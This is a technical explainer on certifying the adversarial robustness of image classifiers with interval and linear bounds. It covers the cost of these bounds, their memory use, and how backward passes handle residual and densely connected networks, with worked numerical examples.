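# Making tight linear bounds cheap enough to certify and train residual and densely connected networks

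## What interval bounds and linear bounds compute

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image's pixel values, returns a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Small changes to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice, can change that prediction. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples. Robustness certification tries to prove, for a given network and image, that no change below a certain size changes the prediction. The usual approach is to compute guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs over all permitted changes. Interval bounds take about as much computation as running the network, but they tend to be loose. Linear bounds also capture how the outputs depend on the pixels, so they are usually tighter, but they always take more computation. Much of the research since 2017 has tried to reduce that computation enough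 to train large networks with linear bounds.

### Margins and certificates

In the standard setting, each pixel may change by at most ε. The allowed images form a box around the original image x₀, called an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. With pixel values between 0 and 1, common choices of ε are 0.1 or 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 2/255 or 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

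Let f_j(x) be the score of class j, and y the true class. The margin against class j is

m_j(x) = f_y(x) − f_j(x).

The network classifies x correctly when all its margins are positive. Certifying x₀ means proving that they stay positive everywhere in the box, and a positive lower bound on each margin over the box is enough to prove this. A negative lower bound is inconclusive because the image may be vulnerable or the bound may be loose.

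The certified error of a network is the share of test images that it misclassifies or that lack a certificate, so it is an upper bound on the error an attacker could cause. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with such bounds and reached a certified error of 5.82% at ε = 0.1. Projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that uses gradients to search for a perturbation that increases the loss, caused errors on 4.11% of the images, so the true worst-case error lies between the two figures. A network of the same design with ordinary training had a lower error on clean images, 1.07% against 1.80%, but PGD raised its error to 81.68%, and the bounds certified none of its predictions.

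Robustness can in principle be verified exactly, but the problem is NP-complete for networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values by zero. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the CROWN bounds, notes that the exact solver Reluplex can take several hours on one input to a network of 300 neurons. Attacks take little compute, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the network is robust. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten eight on which 200 steps of PGD with ten random restarts failed at ε = 0.1, but an exhaustive search found a permitted perturbation that made the network classify it as a two.

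### From margins to a training loss

Ordinary training produces networks that can hardly be certified with bounds that take little compute, so certified training puts the bounds into the loss. It aims to minimise the worst loss anywhere in the box around each training image. Adversarial training estimates that worst loss with an attack, which gives a value at or below the true maximum. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that lowering this value does not guarantee a lower maximum. Certified training instead lowers an upper bound, which the true maximum is guaranteed not to exceed.

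The upper bound follows directly from the margins. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, depends on the scores only through their differences:

L = log(1 + Σ exp(−m_j)),

where the sum runs over all classes other than y. Every term shrinks as its margin grows. Put the lower bound of each margin in place of the margin, and the result is at least as large as the loss at any point in the box. Wong and Kolter proved this for every monotone loss that stays the same when all scores shift by a common constant. With three classes and lower bounds of 2 and 1 on the two margins, for example, no perturbation can push the loss above log(1 + e⁻² + e⁻¹), about 0.41. That would usually be an overestimate even if both lower bounds were exact, because the perturbation that hurts one margin most is rarely the one that hurts the other most.

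Gradient descent needs the derivative of this loss with respect to the weights, which requires differentiating the bounds. Automatic differentiation can handle them like any other layer because they consist of matrix products, sums and simple piecewise functions. However, training requires computing the bounds much more often. A finished network needs them once per test image, but during training the weights change at every step and invalidate the old bounds, so every image in every batch needs new ones. For a network with over 10,000 neurons, the CROWN paper by Zhang and colleagues reports about one minute per certificate on one processor core, which is acceptable for checking a finished network but too slow for training.

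### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries one lower and one upper number per neuron forward through the network. At the input these are x₀ − ε and x₀ + ε. Now take an affine layer z = Wh + b, a form that covers both fully connected and convolutional layers, and suppose that h lies between l and u. Gowal and colleagues work with the midpoint μ = (l + u)/2 and the radius r = (u − l)/2:

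new midpoint = Wμ + b, new radius = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The new bounds are the midpoint minus and plus the radius. A ReLU is an increasing function, so it simply maps the two ends: [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The whole computation costs about two ordinary passes through the network.

Bounding each class score separately and then subtracting can give a loose bound on the margin. Suppose the true class scores 3h and a rival class scores 2h, with h between 0 and 1. The separate bounds are [0, 3] and [0, 2], and subtracting them gives a margin of at least −2, but the actual margin is h, which is never negative. Gowal and colleagues therefore fold the subtraction into the last weight matrix, so that the network outputs margins directly. Linear methods do the same.

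The IBP rules give the narrowest possible interval for each neuron in a single layer when only a box is known about the layer's input. The bounds get looser from layer to layer because a box lets each neuron take its extreme value regardless of the others, even though they all depend on the same pixels.

### Linear relaxation bounds

Linear relaxation bounds (LiRPA) preserve part of that shared dependence. They enclose each output between two linear functions of the input that hold throughout the box. Affine layers fit this form exactly, so only the activations need approximating.

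Suppose a neuron's value z before the ReLU lies in [l, u]. If l ≥ 0 the ReLU is the identity, and if u ≤ 0 it is constantly zero; neither case needs an approximation. Otherwise the neuron is "unstable", and

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), and no valid upper line is lower anywhere on the interval. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. The area between the two lines is (u − l)(α|l| + (1 − α)u)/2. This is linear in α, so it is smallest at α = 1 if u exceeds |l|, and at α = 0 if |l| exceeds u. CROWN uses this rule, as does DeepPoly, a mathematically identical method. Wong and Kolter had given the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN improved the certified radius by up to 26% over Fast-Lin, which also uses equal slopes. Newer tools optimise a separate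 α for each neuron by gradient descent, as *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes.

All of this requires l and u for every hidden neuron. Narrower intervals leave fewer neurons unstable and shrink the gap between the lines at those that remain unstable. Full backward methods, such as CROWN and DeepPoly, compute these intervals with a separate backward pass for each hidden neuron, which takes a lot of computation. The hybrid IBP+backward method takes them from IBP and makes one linear pass from the output. Its version for feedforward networks is the CROWN-IBP method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues.

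The lines of successive layers can be chained together in two directions, both of which Xu, Shi and colleagues define for general networks in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. Forward mode starts at the pixels and computes a lower and an upper linear function of the input for each neuron. Backward mode starts by writing the output as a linear function of the last hidden layer. It then replaces that layer's neurons with their lines and repeats this layer by layer until only pixels remain. Throughout, it keeps a coefficient matrix with one row per bounded output and one column per neuron of the current layer. An affine layer multiplies this matrix by W. At a ReLU layer, a lower bound on the output uses the lower line for neurons with positive coefficients and the upper line for neurons with negative coefficients. For an upper bound, the choice is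 reversed.

The last step turns the linear function into a number. Over the box, a·x + b is smallest when every pixel moves by ε against the sign of its coefficient, which gives

a·x₀ + b − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

If the perturbation is bounded in another ℓp norm, the sum of absolute values becomes the dual norm of a, which is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

### A two-layer example

A network that Xu and colleagues use as an illustration is small enough to follow by hand. The input is (0, 1) and ε = 2, so x₁ ranges over [−2, 2] and x₂ over [−1, 3]. There are two hidden layers of two neurons each, without biases. The first computes

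p₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and p₂ = −3x₁ + 4x₂,

and ReLUs turn these into a₁ and a₂. The second computes

q₁ = 4a₁ − 2a₂ and q₂ = 2a₁ + a₂,

and ReLUs turn these into b₁ and b₂. The output is o = −2b₁ + b₂.

IBP works through the quantities in order, with each ReLU raising negative lower ends to zero before the next layer:

| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | −5 | 7 |
| p₂ | −10 | 18 |
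| q₁ | −36 | 28 |
| q₂ | 0 | 32 |
| o | −56 | 32 |

The backward linear pass can use these same intervals as its inner-layer bounds. With α = 0 throughout, the lines are

0 ≤ a₁ ≤ (7/12)(p₁ + 5), 0 ≤ a₂ ≤ (9/14)(p₂ + 10), 0 ≤ b₁ ≤ (7/16)(q₁ + 36),

and b₂ equals q₂, because q₂ is never negative.

Take the upper bound on o first. The coefficient of b₁ is −2, so b₁ gets its lower line, which is zero. That leaves o ≤ q₂ = 2a₁ + a₂. Both coefficients are now positive, so both neurons get their upper lines, and substituting p₁ and p₂ gives

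o ≤ 0.40x₁ + 3.74x₂ + 12.26.

At the centre (0, 1) the right-hand side is 16. The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 4.14, and twice that is about 8.3, so the upper bound is about 16 + 8.3 = 24.3.

For the lower bound, b₁ gets its upper line, and

o ≥ −0.875q₁ + q₂ − 31.5 = −1.5a₁ + 2.75a₂ − 31.5.

Now a₁ has a negative coefficient and gets its upper line, while a₂ gets its lower line, zero. The result is

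o ≥ −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875,

which is −36.75 at the centre. Subtracting 2 × 2.625 gives −42.

The interval shrinks from [−56, 32] to about [−42, 24.3], and all of the gain comes from cancellation. The IBP value of 32 requires both a₁ = 7, which occurs only at x₁ = 2, and a₂ = 18, which occurs only at x₁ = −2. In the linear bound, x₁ has a coefficient of 2.33 through p₁ and −1.93 through p₂, and the two nearly cancel. At the lower end, IBP reaches −56 by combining b₁ = 28, which requires a₁ = 7, with b₂ = 0, which requires a₁ = 0. The backward pass adds the −3.5a₁ from b₁ to the 2a₁ from b₂, leaving only −1.5a₁.

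Forward mode does only half of this, giving bounds of [−56, 24.3]. It replaces q₂ with a lower bound of zero before combining b₁ and b₂, which removes the 2a₁ that would have offset the other term.

The true output range is narrower than any of these intervals. It runs from −33, at the input (2, 1.5), to about 18.9, at (6/7, 3). The backward pass removes roughly 60% of the gap between the IBP bound and the true value at each end.

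### What "tight" means

The choice α = 0 matters in that example. The area rule would set α = 1 for both first-layer neurons, since 7 exceeds 5 and 18 exceeds 10. The same backward pass, still with the IBP intervals for the inner layers, would then give a lower bound of −66, which is worse than IBP. This happens because a lower line of slope 1 lets a₂ fall to −10, a value that no ReLU can output. With α = 0, the region between the lines stays inside the neuron's IBP box, so a backward pass over IBP inner-layer bounds is never looser than IBP. Choosing the smallest area at each neuron is therefore a heuristic that can loosen the output bound.

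Linear bounds can be much looser than interval bounds on real networks too. In the CROWN-IBP paper, Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST with IBP. At ε = 0.3, its certified error was 10.68% with IBP bounds, 65.26% with CROWN and 97.77% with the equal-slope bounds of Wong and Kolter, because training had shaped the weights to suit interval arithmetic. The ranking of these methods therefore depends on the network and has to be measured. One way is to plot certified accuracy against the perturbation radius and take the area under the curve. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports areas of 0.55 for IBP, 1.68 for CROWN-IBP and 2.93 for DeepPoly, which is the order most people would expect.

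"Tight", in this literature, means that a method uses good linear relaxations of single neurons, not that its bounds are exact. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) considered the best convex relaxation of each layer taken separately. For a ReLU, this is the triangle below the upper line and above both z and 0, so no slope has to be chosen. The experiments solved the resulting linear programs to optimality and took more than 22 CPU-years. The certified radius improved only slightly on that of Wong and Kolter, and the smallest adversarial perturbations that PGD found were still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified radius. CROWN and DeepPoly use weaker relaxations than the triangle, so the same limit applies to them.

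Relaxing the whole network at once would avoid the ceiling, but *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) observes that finding the tightest such relaxation is no easier than exact verification. Methods therefore focus on simpler pieces, such as individual neurons. The same paper derives a relaxation for single neurons that is tighter than the triangle, so the ceiling is specific to this family of bounds.

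### Residual, wide residual and densely connected networks

The rules above describe networks in which each layer feeds only the next. Most networks that people use for harder image tasks connect their layers differently.

A residual network (ResNet) consists of blocks that each contain two or three convolutional layers. If F is the function these layers compute, the block maps its input x to x + F(x). The path that carries x around F is a skip connection, and it makes very deep networks easier to train.

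A wide residual network (WideResNet) has the same blocks as a standard residual network, but fewer of them, and many more channels in each layer. Its name usually gives its depth and its width as a multiple of the standard design's. For example, the WideResNet-10-10 that Gowal and colleagues trained on a reduced version of the ImageNet photographs has depth 10 and ten times the standard width.

A densely connected network (DenseNet) also consists of blocks, but each layer in a block receives the outputs of all earlier layers in that block, concatenated instead of added. Each layer adds only a few channels, and the inputs grow steadily through the block. An early layer in a long block can therefore feed a dozen or more later layers directly, and a backward pass has to collect coefficients from all of them before it can continue back through that early layer.

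## Why full linear bounds are expensive

Full backward bounds require a lot of computation even in a feedforward network without skip connections. Nearly all of it goes into the separate backward passes that bound the hidden neurons, rather than the final pass from the output.

### Counting the operations

The estimates here are for a fully connected network with L affine layers, n neurons in the input and every hidden layer, and K classes, where K is much smaller than n. They count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, and leave out biases and activations, which add only about n operations per layer. Each affine layer multiplies a vector of n numbers by an n × n matrix, which takes n² operations, so a plain pass through the network takes about Ln².

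Before the ReLU, the value of a neuron in layer m is a weighted sum of the n neurons in layer m − 1, so the backward pass that bounds it starts with a row of n coefficients. To cross a layer, the pass multiplies each coefficient by the slope of the line chosen for that neuron, which takes n operations, and then multiplies the row by the layer's weight matrix, which takes n². The pass crosses m − 1 layers before only pixels remain, so one bound on one neuron takes about (m − 1)n² operations.

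Layer m has n such neurons. Their rows form an n × n coefficient matrix, and crossing a layer becomes a product of two n × n matrices, at n³ operations. Layer m therefore costs (m − 1)n³, and all hidden layers together cost

n³(1 + 2 + … + (L − 2)) = n³(L − 1)(L − 2)/2.

The outputs add only (L − 1)Kn². The total grows as L²n³, which is Ln (roughly the number of neurons in the network) times the computation of a plain pass. The CROWN-IBP paper by Zhang and colleagues gives the same result, O(Ln²(Ln + K)) in the notation used here.

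With six layers of 1,000 neurons and constants ignored, the formulas give:

| Computation | Operations | Relative to a plain pass |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pass | 6 million | 1 |
| Full backward bounds | 36 billion | 6,000 |

The exact sum is somewhat smaller. The hidden layers need 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 matrix products of a billion operations each. CROWN carries separate matrices for lower and upper bounds, which doubles this to 20 billion operations, as many as in about 3,300 plain passes. Lower bounds for ten outputs add 50 million operations.

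Other papers give the same complexity in different notation. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) gives O(n²N³) for DeepPoly, where n is the number of affine layers and N is the largest number of neurons in a layer. This is O(L²n³) for L layers of at most n neurons. *Certified but Private* (2026), a paper on zero-knowledge proofs about neural networks, gives O(m²n³) for CROWN, with m layers of n neurons.

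### Whether neurons can share the work

Each neuron in layer m is a weighted sum of neurons from layer m − 1, which the method has already bounded. With the equal slopes of Fast-Lin and of Wong and Kolter, the method can partly reuse those earlier passes, because the slopes at a given ReLU layer are the same whichever neuron it is bounding. One more multiplication therefore turns the coefficient matrix for layer m − 1 into the one for layer m.

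CROWN's slopes depend on the signs of the coefficients, which differ from one bounded neuron to the next. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) concludes that CROWN needs as many copies of the matrix product as there are neurons and has much higher complexity than Fast-Lin. That is true if the product is built up from the input side. A backward pass, which the paper describes as the usual implementation, avoids the copies because each row uses only its own slopes. This takes n operations per row.

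Equal slopes don't lower the order of the time complexity either. The upper lines have offsets, and adding these up requires the coefficients at every earlier ReLU layer. There is still one n × n matrix for every pair of layers, and each takes n³ operations to compute. Zhang and colleagues accordingly give the same complexity for CROWN and for Wong and Kolter's method. CROWN takes about twice as many operations, because equal slopes let Wong and Kolter's method use one matrix for both the lower and the upper bound.

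### Counting in passes

The formulas in L and n only fit networks whose layers all have the same size. For a general network it is easier to take the cost of one plain pass, r, as the unit:

| Method | Cost | Meaning of the factor |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | O(r) | none; two numbers per neuron |
| Forward linear bounds | O(D_x r) | D_x is the number of inputs that may change |
| One backward pass from the output | O(D_y r) | D_y is the number of bounded outputs |
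| Full backward bounds | O(Nr) | N is the number of neurons that need bounds, outputs included |

The IBP count holds if the interval rule for each operation takes at most a constant multiple of the operation's own compute. Affine layers meet this condition because their interval rule needs one product with W and one with |W|.

In forward mode, every neuron has linear functions with D_x coefficients. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so D_x is 3,072 when every pixel may change. If an attacker could change only ten pixels, D_x would be 30. The count also assumes that operations on these coefficients take as much computation per coefficient as the original operation takes per value.

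The count for one backward pass assumes that the inner-layer bounds are already available, for example from IBP, and that crossing an operation backward takes about as much computation as it does when computing gradients. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, makes this comparison. Gradient computation starts from a single number, the loss, and carries one row. CIFAR-10 has nine margins, each of which needs its own row, so D_y is 9.

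For full backward bounds in the uniform network, N is approximately Ln. This N covers the whole network, whereas the N of Müller and colleagues covers one layer. Multiplying it by r = Ln² gives L²n³ again. This overcounts the work, because it includes a pass through the whole network for every neuron, and a neuron in the second layer needs only a short pass. The overestimate can be considerable in convolutional networks, where the early layers often contain most of the neurons.

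N may also be smaller than the number of hidden neurons. Luna, the tool by LeCates and Wu, first runs IBP and then starts backward passes only for neurons that IBP leaves unstable, because a narrower range would not help the stable ones. Luna also skips the first affine layer, for which IBP is already exact. In the six-layer example, skipping that layer leaves at most 4,000 hidden neurons. If a quarter of those were unstable, N would be 1,000. The reduction depends on the weights and on ε, so it is not guaranteed for an arbitrary network.

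For convolutional layers, O(Nr) is correct only if the backward pass also benefits from sparse connections as much as the plain pass does. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid has 65,536 neurons, but with 3 × 3 filters and 64 input channels, each neuron reads only 576 values. Zhang and colleagues found no efficient GPU operation for multiplying two convolutions with a layer of slopes between them. Existing implementations either unfolded at least one convolution into a full matrix or used sparse matrices, which ran poorly on GPUs. If the previous layer is the same size, an unfolded row has 65,536 entries instead of 576, so the arithmetic grows by a factor of about 114. A pass that starts at a small fully connected output layer avoids this problem because it can use the same transposed convolutions as gradient computation.

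### Width and depth

Doubling the width n multiplies L²n³ by eight, which raises the example's 36 billion operations to 288 billion. Doubling the depth L instead multiplies the count by four, to 144 billion. Either change doubles the number of neurons to bound, but a plain pass takes four times as many operations in the wider network and twice as many in the deeper one.

Doubling the channels of a convolutional network has the same effect as doubling n. Doubling the height and width of the images increases Nr more, by a factor of sixteen, because it quadruples both the number of neurons and the computation in a plain pass. Typical sizes add to the difference, since an image network may have a few dozen layers but tens of thousands of neurons in one layer.

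In these comparisons, widening a network adds more operations than deepening it because the other dimension stays fixed. If the number of weights stays fixed instead, the deeper network takes more operations. A network with 24 layers of 500 neurons has the same 6 million weights as the example, but its full backward bounds take 72 billion operations, twice as many.

### Memory

In the example, one coefficient matrix has a million entries and takes 4 MB at four bytes each. CROWN needs one such matrix for the lower bounds and another for the upper bounds. Each image in a batch needs its own pair because the ranges, and therefore the slopes, differ between images. For a batch of 128 images, the matrices take about 1 GB. Apart from the weights, a plain pass needs only 1,000 numbers per image at a time.

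A program certifying a finished network can discard each matrix after crossing the next layer, but training normally has to keep them. The gradient of a matrix product with respect to the weights depends on the coefficients that entered the product, so automatic differentiation stores them until it has computed that gradient. Ignoring constants, it stores L² matrices of n² entries each, or 36 million numbers per image. These take 144 MB, and a batch of 128 images takes about 18 GB. Ordinary training stores Ln activations per image, or about 3 MB for the whole batch. The ratio is Ln, the same as for arithmetic. A program could recompute the matrices instead of storing them, but that would add to an already large amount of arithmetic.

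For convolutional layers, the coefficient matrix for a single image can exceed a GPU's memory. Between two layers of 65,536 neurons each, a full matrix has 4.3 billion entries and takes 17 GB, more than the 11 GB on the single GPU that Zhang and colleagues used for most of their timing experiments. Many of the entries are zero, because each neuron depends only on a small window of the layer before it, but a program that stores the full matrix still needs space for them.

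Memory is often the limit before time is, because a slow computation eventually finishes, but a program that runs out of memory stops. Reducing the batch size helps only until one image is left, and smaller batches use the hardware less efficiently. Zhang and colleagues had to reduce the batch size when they timed training with Wong and Kolter's bounds, even with random projections, which estimate the bounds from 50 random vectors instead of carrying one row per neuron. Without the projections, the method ran only on their smallest networks. On a four-layer MNIST network, the method with projections still needed four times as much memory as CROWN-IBP and took eight times as long.

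### Do GPUs make the count irrelevant?

Full backward bounds are well suited to a GPU, which performs thousands of operations at once. Müller and colleagues point out that the passes for all neurons in one layer are independent, so the GPU can run them in parallel. Performing 6,000 times as many operations may therefore take less than 6,000 times as long.

A GPU that sustained 10 trillion operations per second would finish the example's 36 billion operations in under 4 milliseconds, which is fast enough to certify a small network. Training needs far more of these computations. Zhang and colleagues trained their smaller CIFAR-10 networks for 200 epochs on 50,000 images, which would require computing the bounds 10 million times. At the same speed, that would take ten hours, compared with six seconds for the plain passes. With 10,000 neurons per layer, the bounds would take more than a year.

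The method also cannot bound different layers in parallel. To bound layer m, it needs the lines of all earlier layers, and it must compute those layers' bounds to get the lines. The example requires 15 matrix products in sequence, including five for the output, while a plain pass requires six. Plain passes also benefit from parallel hardware, since a GPU can process many images together. Once both computations use the GPU fully, their running times should differ by roughly the ratio of their operation counts.

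Measured training times do not always follow the operation count. Zhang and colleagues trained two MNIST networks of equal depth, one with four times as many channels as the other and twice as many neurons in its fully connected layers. IBP training took 290 seconds on the narrow network and 364 on the wide one, a far smaller increase than in the arithmetic, probably because neither network filled the GPU. With Wong and Kolter's bounds, training time rose from 12,649 to 35,518 seconds. Across five MNIST networks, training with these bounds took from 7 times as long as IBP on the smallest network to 156 times as long on the one with the most channels. These ratios are well below N, but the random projections had already removed much of the dependence on width, so the ratios are of little use for estimating how long exact full backward bounds would take.

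Parallel hardware does not shrink the coefficient matrices. According to Müller and colleagues, implementations that rely on standard GPU matrix routines run out of memory at about 170,000 neurons. Specialised programs that skip the zeros can handle larger networks, but they still have limits. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) compared their own system with several existing DeepPoly implementations. The largest network that any existing implementation completed was a 34-layer residual network with about 968,000 neurons, and none completed ResNet50, which has 2.94 million. Singh and colleagues also report that the GPU often sits idle between matrix products while the CPU works out which blocks of coefficients to multiply next, a delay that operation counts leave out.

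## Bounding networks with skip and dense connections

In a feedforward network, a backward pass gets all the coefficients for a layer from the one layer after it. In a residual or densely connected network, a layer can feed several later layers, and its effect on the output is the sum of its effects through them. IBP needs almost no change, because the interval rule for addition adds the lower ends of the incoming intervals and, separately, the upper ends. Linear bounds need a rule for combining the coefficients from different branches, and the order in which the backward pass visits the layers starts to matter.

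### A dual network with reversed skip connections

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, extended the method of Wong and Kolter to such networks. They write every layer as a sum of functions of the layers before it:

z_i = Σ f_ij(z_j), summed over all j < i.

Here z₁ is the input image, z_k is the vector of class scores, and f_ij maps layer j to layer i. Each activation counts as a separate layer. Most of the functions f_ij are zero. A feedforward network has nonzero functions only between neighbouring layers, a residual block adds one that copies z_j unchanged, and a dense block can use all of them.

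The quantity to bound is the margin c·z_k, where c has a 1 for the true class, a −1 for the rival class and zeros elsewhere. Wong and colleagues treat this as a minimisation problem with the layer equations as constraints, and attach a vector of multipliers ν_i to each layer. With the signs chosen so that ν_k = c (the paper uses the opposite signs), the following holds for any values of the other multipliers:

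c·z_k = ν₁·z₁ + Σ [ Σ ν_j·f_ji(z_i) − ν_i·z_i ].

The outer sum runs over i from 1 to k − 1, and the inner sum over all j > i. Together, the inner sums add up to the total of ν_j·z_j over every layer j after the input. The subtracted terms cancel everything in this total except ν_k·z_k.

Each square bracket contains the values of only one layer, so it can be minimised on its own. The minima add up to a valid lower bound because a sum is never less than the sum of its terms' minima. The equation groups terms by the layer that supplies a value because grouping them by the layer that uses it would leave several layers' values in one bracket whenever there is a skip connection.

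The minimum of a bracket is the negative of a conjugate function. The conjugate of a function g is g*(y) = max (x·y − g(x)), with the maximum taken over x. An exact conjugate can be hard to compute, so Wong and colleagues allow any upper bound on it. They call such a bound a dual layer, together with the rule that sets ν_i from the multipliers of later layers. For an affine layer Wz_i + b, the bracket is

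(Wᵀν_{i+1} − ν_i)·z_i + ν_{i+1}·b.

If z_i can take any value, this has a finite minimum only when ν_i = Wᵀν_{i+1}, and that minimum is ν_{i+1}·b, with no loss. For an unstable ReLU, ν_i is ν_{i+1} times u/(u − l), and the bound loosens by |l| times |ν_i| at each neuron with a negative coefficient. These are the equal slopes of the earlier method, and the vectors ν_i are the rows that a backward pass carries.

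Now suppose that layer s feeds the next layer through a matrix V and also skips ahead to layer t, which adds z_s to its other input. The bracket for z_s contains one more term, ν_t·z_s, and the condition becomes

ν_s = Vᵀν_{s+1} + ν_t.

The skip connection carries z_s forward to the addition in the original network, and carries ν_t from the addition back to layer s in the dual network. A layer in a dense block gets one such backward term from every later layer that uses its output.

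Wong and colleagues trained residual networks this way on CIFAR-10, with four residual blocks and 107,496 hidden units, using random projections to make the computation feasible. Their equation for z_i allows only sums of functions that each depend on a single layer. This is enough for additions and concatenations, but not for products of two layers' outputs, such as those in a Transformer's attention layers.

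### The backward pass on a general graph

Xu and colleagues removed that limit by computing bounds over the network's computational graph, which has a node for every operation and an edge from each node to the nodes that use its result. Researchers had already extended linear bounds to residual networks, graph networks, recurrent networks and Transformers, but each extension needed its own derivation and code. The graph method needs only one backward rule per type of operation.

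Each node i has a coefficient matrix A_i for the lower bound and another for the upper bound. At the start, the output node has the identity matrix and all other nodes have zeros. The algorithm also stores, for each node, the number of successors that it has not yet processed. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take a node i from the queue, which at first holds only the output node.
2. Apply the backward rule for its operation. This replaces A_i h_i, where h_i is the node's value, with a linear bound in terms of the node's inputs.
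3. Add the resulting coefficient matrices to those already at the inputs, and add the constant to a running total for the whole pass.
4. Clear A_i, and lower the count of each input by one. If a count reaches zero and the node is not an input of the whole graph, put it in the queue.

A residual block shows the effect of the counts. Let the block compute p = W₁x, a = ReLU(p), q = W₂a and s = x + q. The pass arrives at s with a matrix A, and D is the diagonal matrix of slopes that it chooses at the ReLU:

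| Node processed | Coefficients added | Successors of x left |
|---|---|---|
| s = x + q | A at x and A at q | 1 |
| q = W₂a | AW₂ at a | 1 |
| a = ReLU(p) | AW₂D at p | 1 |
| p = W₁x | AW₂DW₁ at x | 0 |

The skip connection's coefficients reach x in the first step, but the pass continues through x only after the other branch's coefficients have reached it too. It then propagates their sum, the single matrix A + AW₂DW₁.

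If the pass moved on before collecting all of a layer's coefficients, it could return later with the missing ones and still give valid bounds. However, it would have to cross all earlier layers again, and the bounds could be looser. Suppose that a ReLU's output h feeds two layers, whose coefficients for it are 2 and −1.5, and that its input z lies in [−1, 1]. Adding the coefficients first leaves 0.5h, and a lower line of slope 0 gives a lower bound of 0. If the pass handles them separately, the same lower line gives 0 for 2h, but −1.5h needs the upper line and becomes −0.75(z + 1), which can be as low as −1.5. This bound is looser because the two lines use different values of h for the same input.

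The counts must leave out successors that do not affect the bounded quantity. This matters for full backward bounds, which treat each inner layer in turn as the output. When the pass bounds p in the example, x has one relevant successor, since s comes later and does not affect p. If the algorithm also counted s, it would wait for coefficients that never arrive. Xu and colleagues therefore first search backward from the bounded node to find the successors that affect it.

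Luna, the C++ tool by LeCates and Wu, uses the same scheme, with what they call a pending count. But it passes constants back along with the coefficients, so a node with two inputs could add the same constant once per branch. To prevent this, Luna attaches the constant only to the first input. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping a single total of the constants outside the graph.

### Why the result is a valid bound

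The proof by Xu and colleagues follows one inequality through the algorithm. For the lower bound, with h_o as the output and d as the running constant, it is

Σ A_i h_i + d ≤ h_o for every permitted input,

where the sum runs over all nodes. At the start, the left side is simply h_o, so the inequality holds with equality. Processing a node replaces A_i h_i with something that is never larger. The left side can only fall, so the inequality still holds. The upper bound works the same way in the other direction.

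We can show by induction that the algorithm finishes with coefficients only at the inputs of the graph. A computational graph has no cycles, so we can number its nodes so that each has a higher number than its inputs. The output comes first in the backward order and has no relevant successors. Suppose the algorithm has processed every node above some number exactly once. These include all successors of the next lower node, so that node's count has reached zero exactly once, and the algorithm processes it once too. Nothing can add coefficients to the node after that, because all its successors are finished. Every node except the inputs therefore ends with a zero matrix.

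The argument assumes that the backward rule for each operation is valid. For a ReLU, this requires that its input lies in the interval [l, u] used to draw the lines, so the inner-layer bounds must already be valid. The argument also assumes exact arithmetic. LeCates and Wu state that Luna's guarantees, like those of other leading tools, hold only up to floating-point rounding.

Code can contain mistakes even when the proof on paper is correct. LeanDojo's *Verification* describes an implementation of IBP and CROWN, written for the proof assistant Lean, that runs on a graph of this kind. Soundness theorems cover some of the supported operations, and the system marks results imported from outside verifiers as requiring separate trust.

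### Counting connections instead of paths

In a network of B residual blocks, a signal can take the skip connection or the convolutional branch at each block, so there are 2^B paths from input to output. A 34-layer ResNet has 16 blocks and 65,536 paths. The backward pass never follows each path separately, which would soon become impossible as B grows.

Two blocks without activations are enough to see why. If they compute (I + W₁)x and then (I + W₂) times the result, the whole map is

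(I + W₂)(I + W₁) = I + W₁ + W₂ + W₂W₁.

The right side has one term per path. To apply the left side to a row of coefficients, the backward pass multiplies the row by W₂ and adds the original row, then does the same with W₁. With activations, the pass first multiplies by slopes that depend on the sum of the incoming coefficients. Each block still needs one backward pass through its layers and one matrix addition, so 16 blocks need 16 additions.

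The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of connections, each weighted by the work its operation requires. The same is true of ordinary gradient computation, for the same reason. A plain pass also uses every connection once, so a backward pass with D_y rows still takes O(D_y r) computation, as in a feedforward network. This figure depends on the usual assumptions and on merging the coefficients at each node before the pass moves on. Full backward bounds likewise still take O(Nr) computation.

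### Dense blocks

In a dense block of m layers, layer i receives the block's input and the outputs of the i − 1 layers before it. The layers therefore have m(m + 1)/2 incoming connections in total, and another m + 1 connections link the block's input and each layer to the block's concatenated output. A block with 12 layers has 91 connections and 2^12 = 4,096 paths from input to output, because a signal can pass through any subset of the layers.

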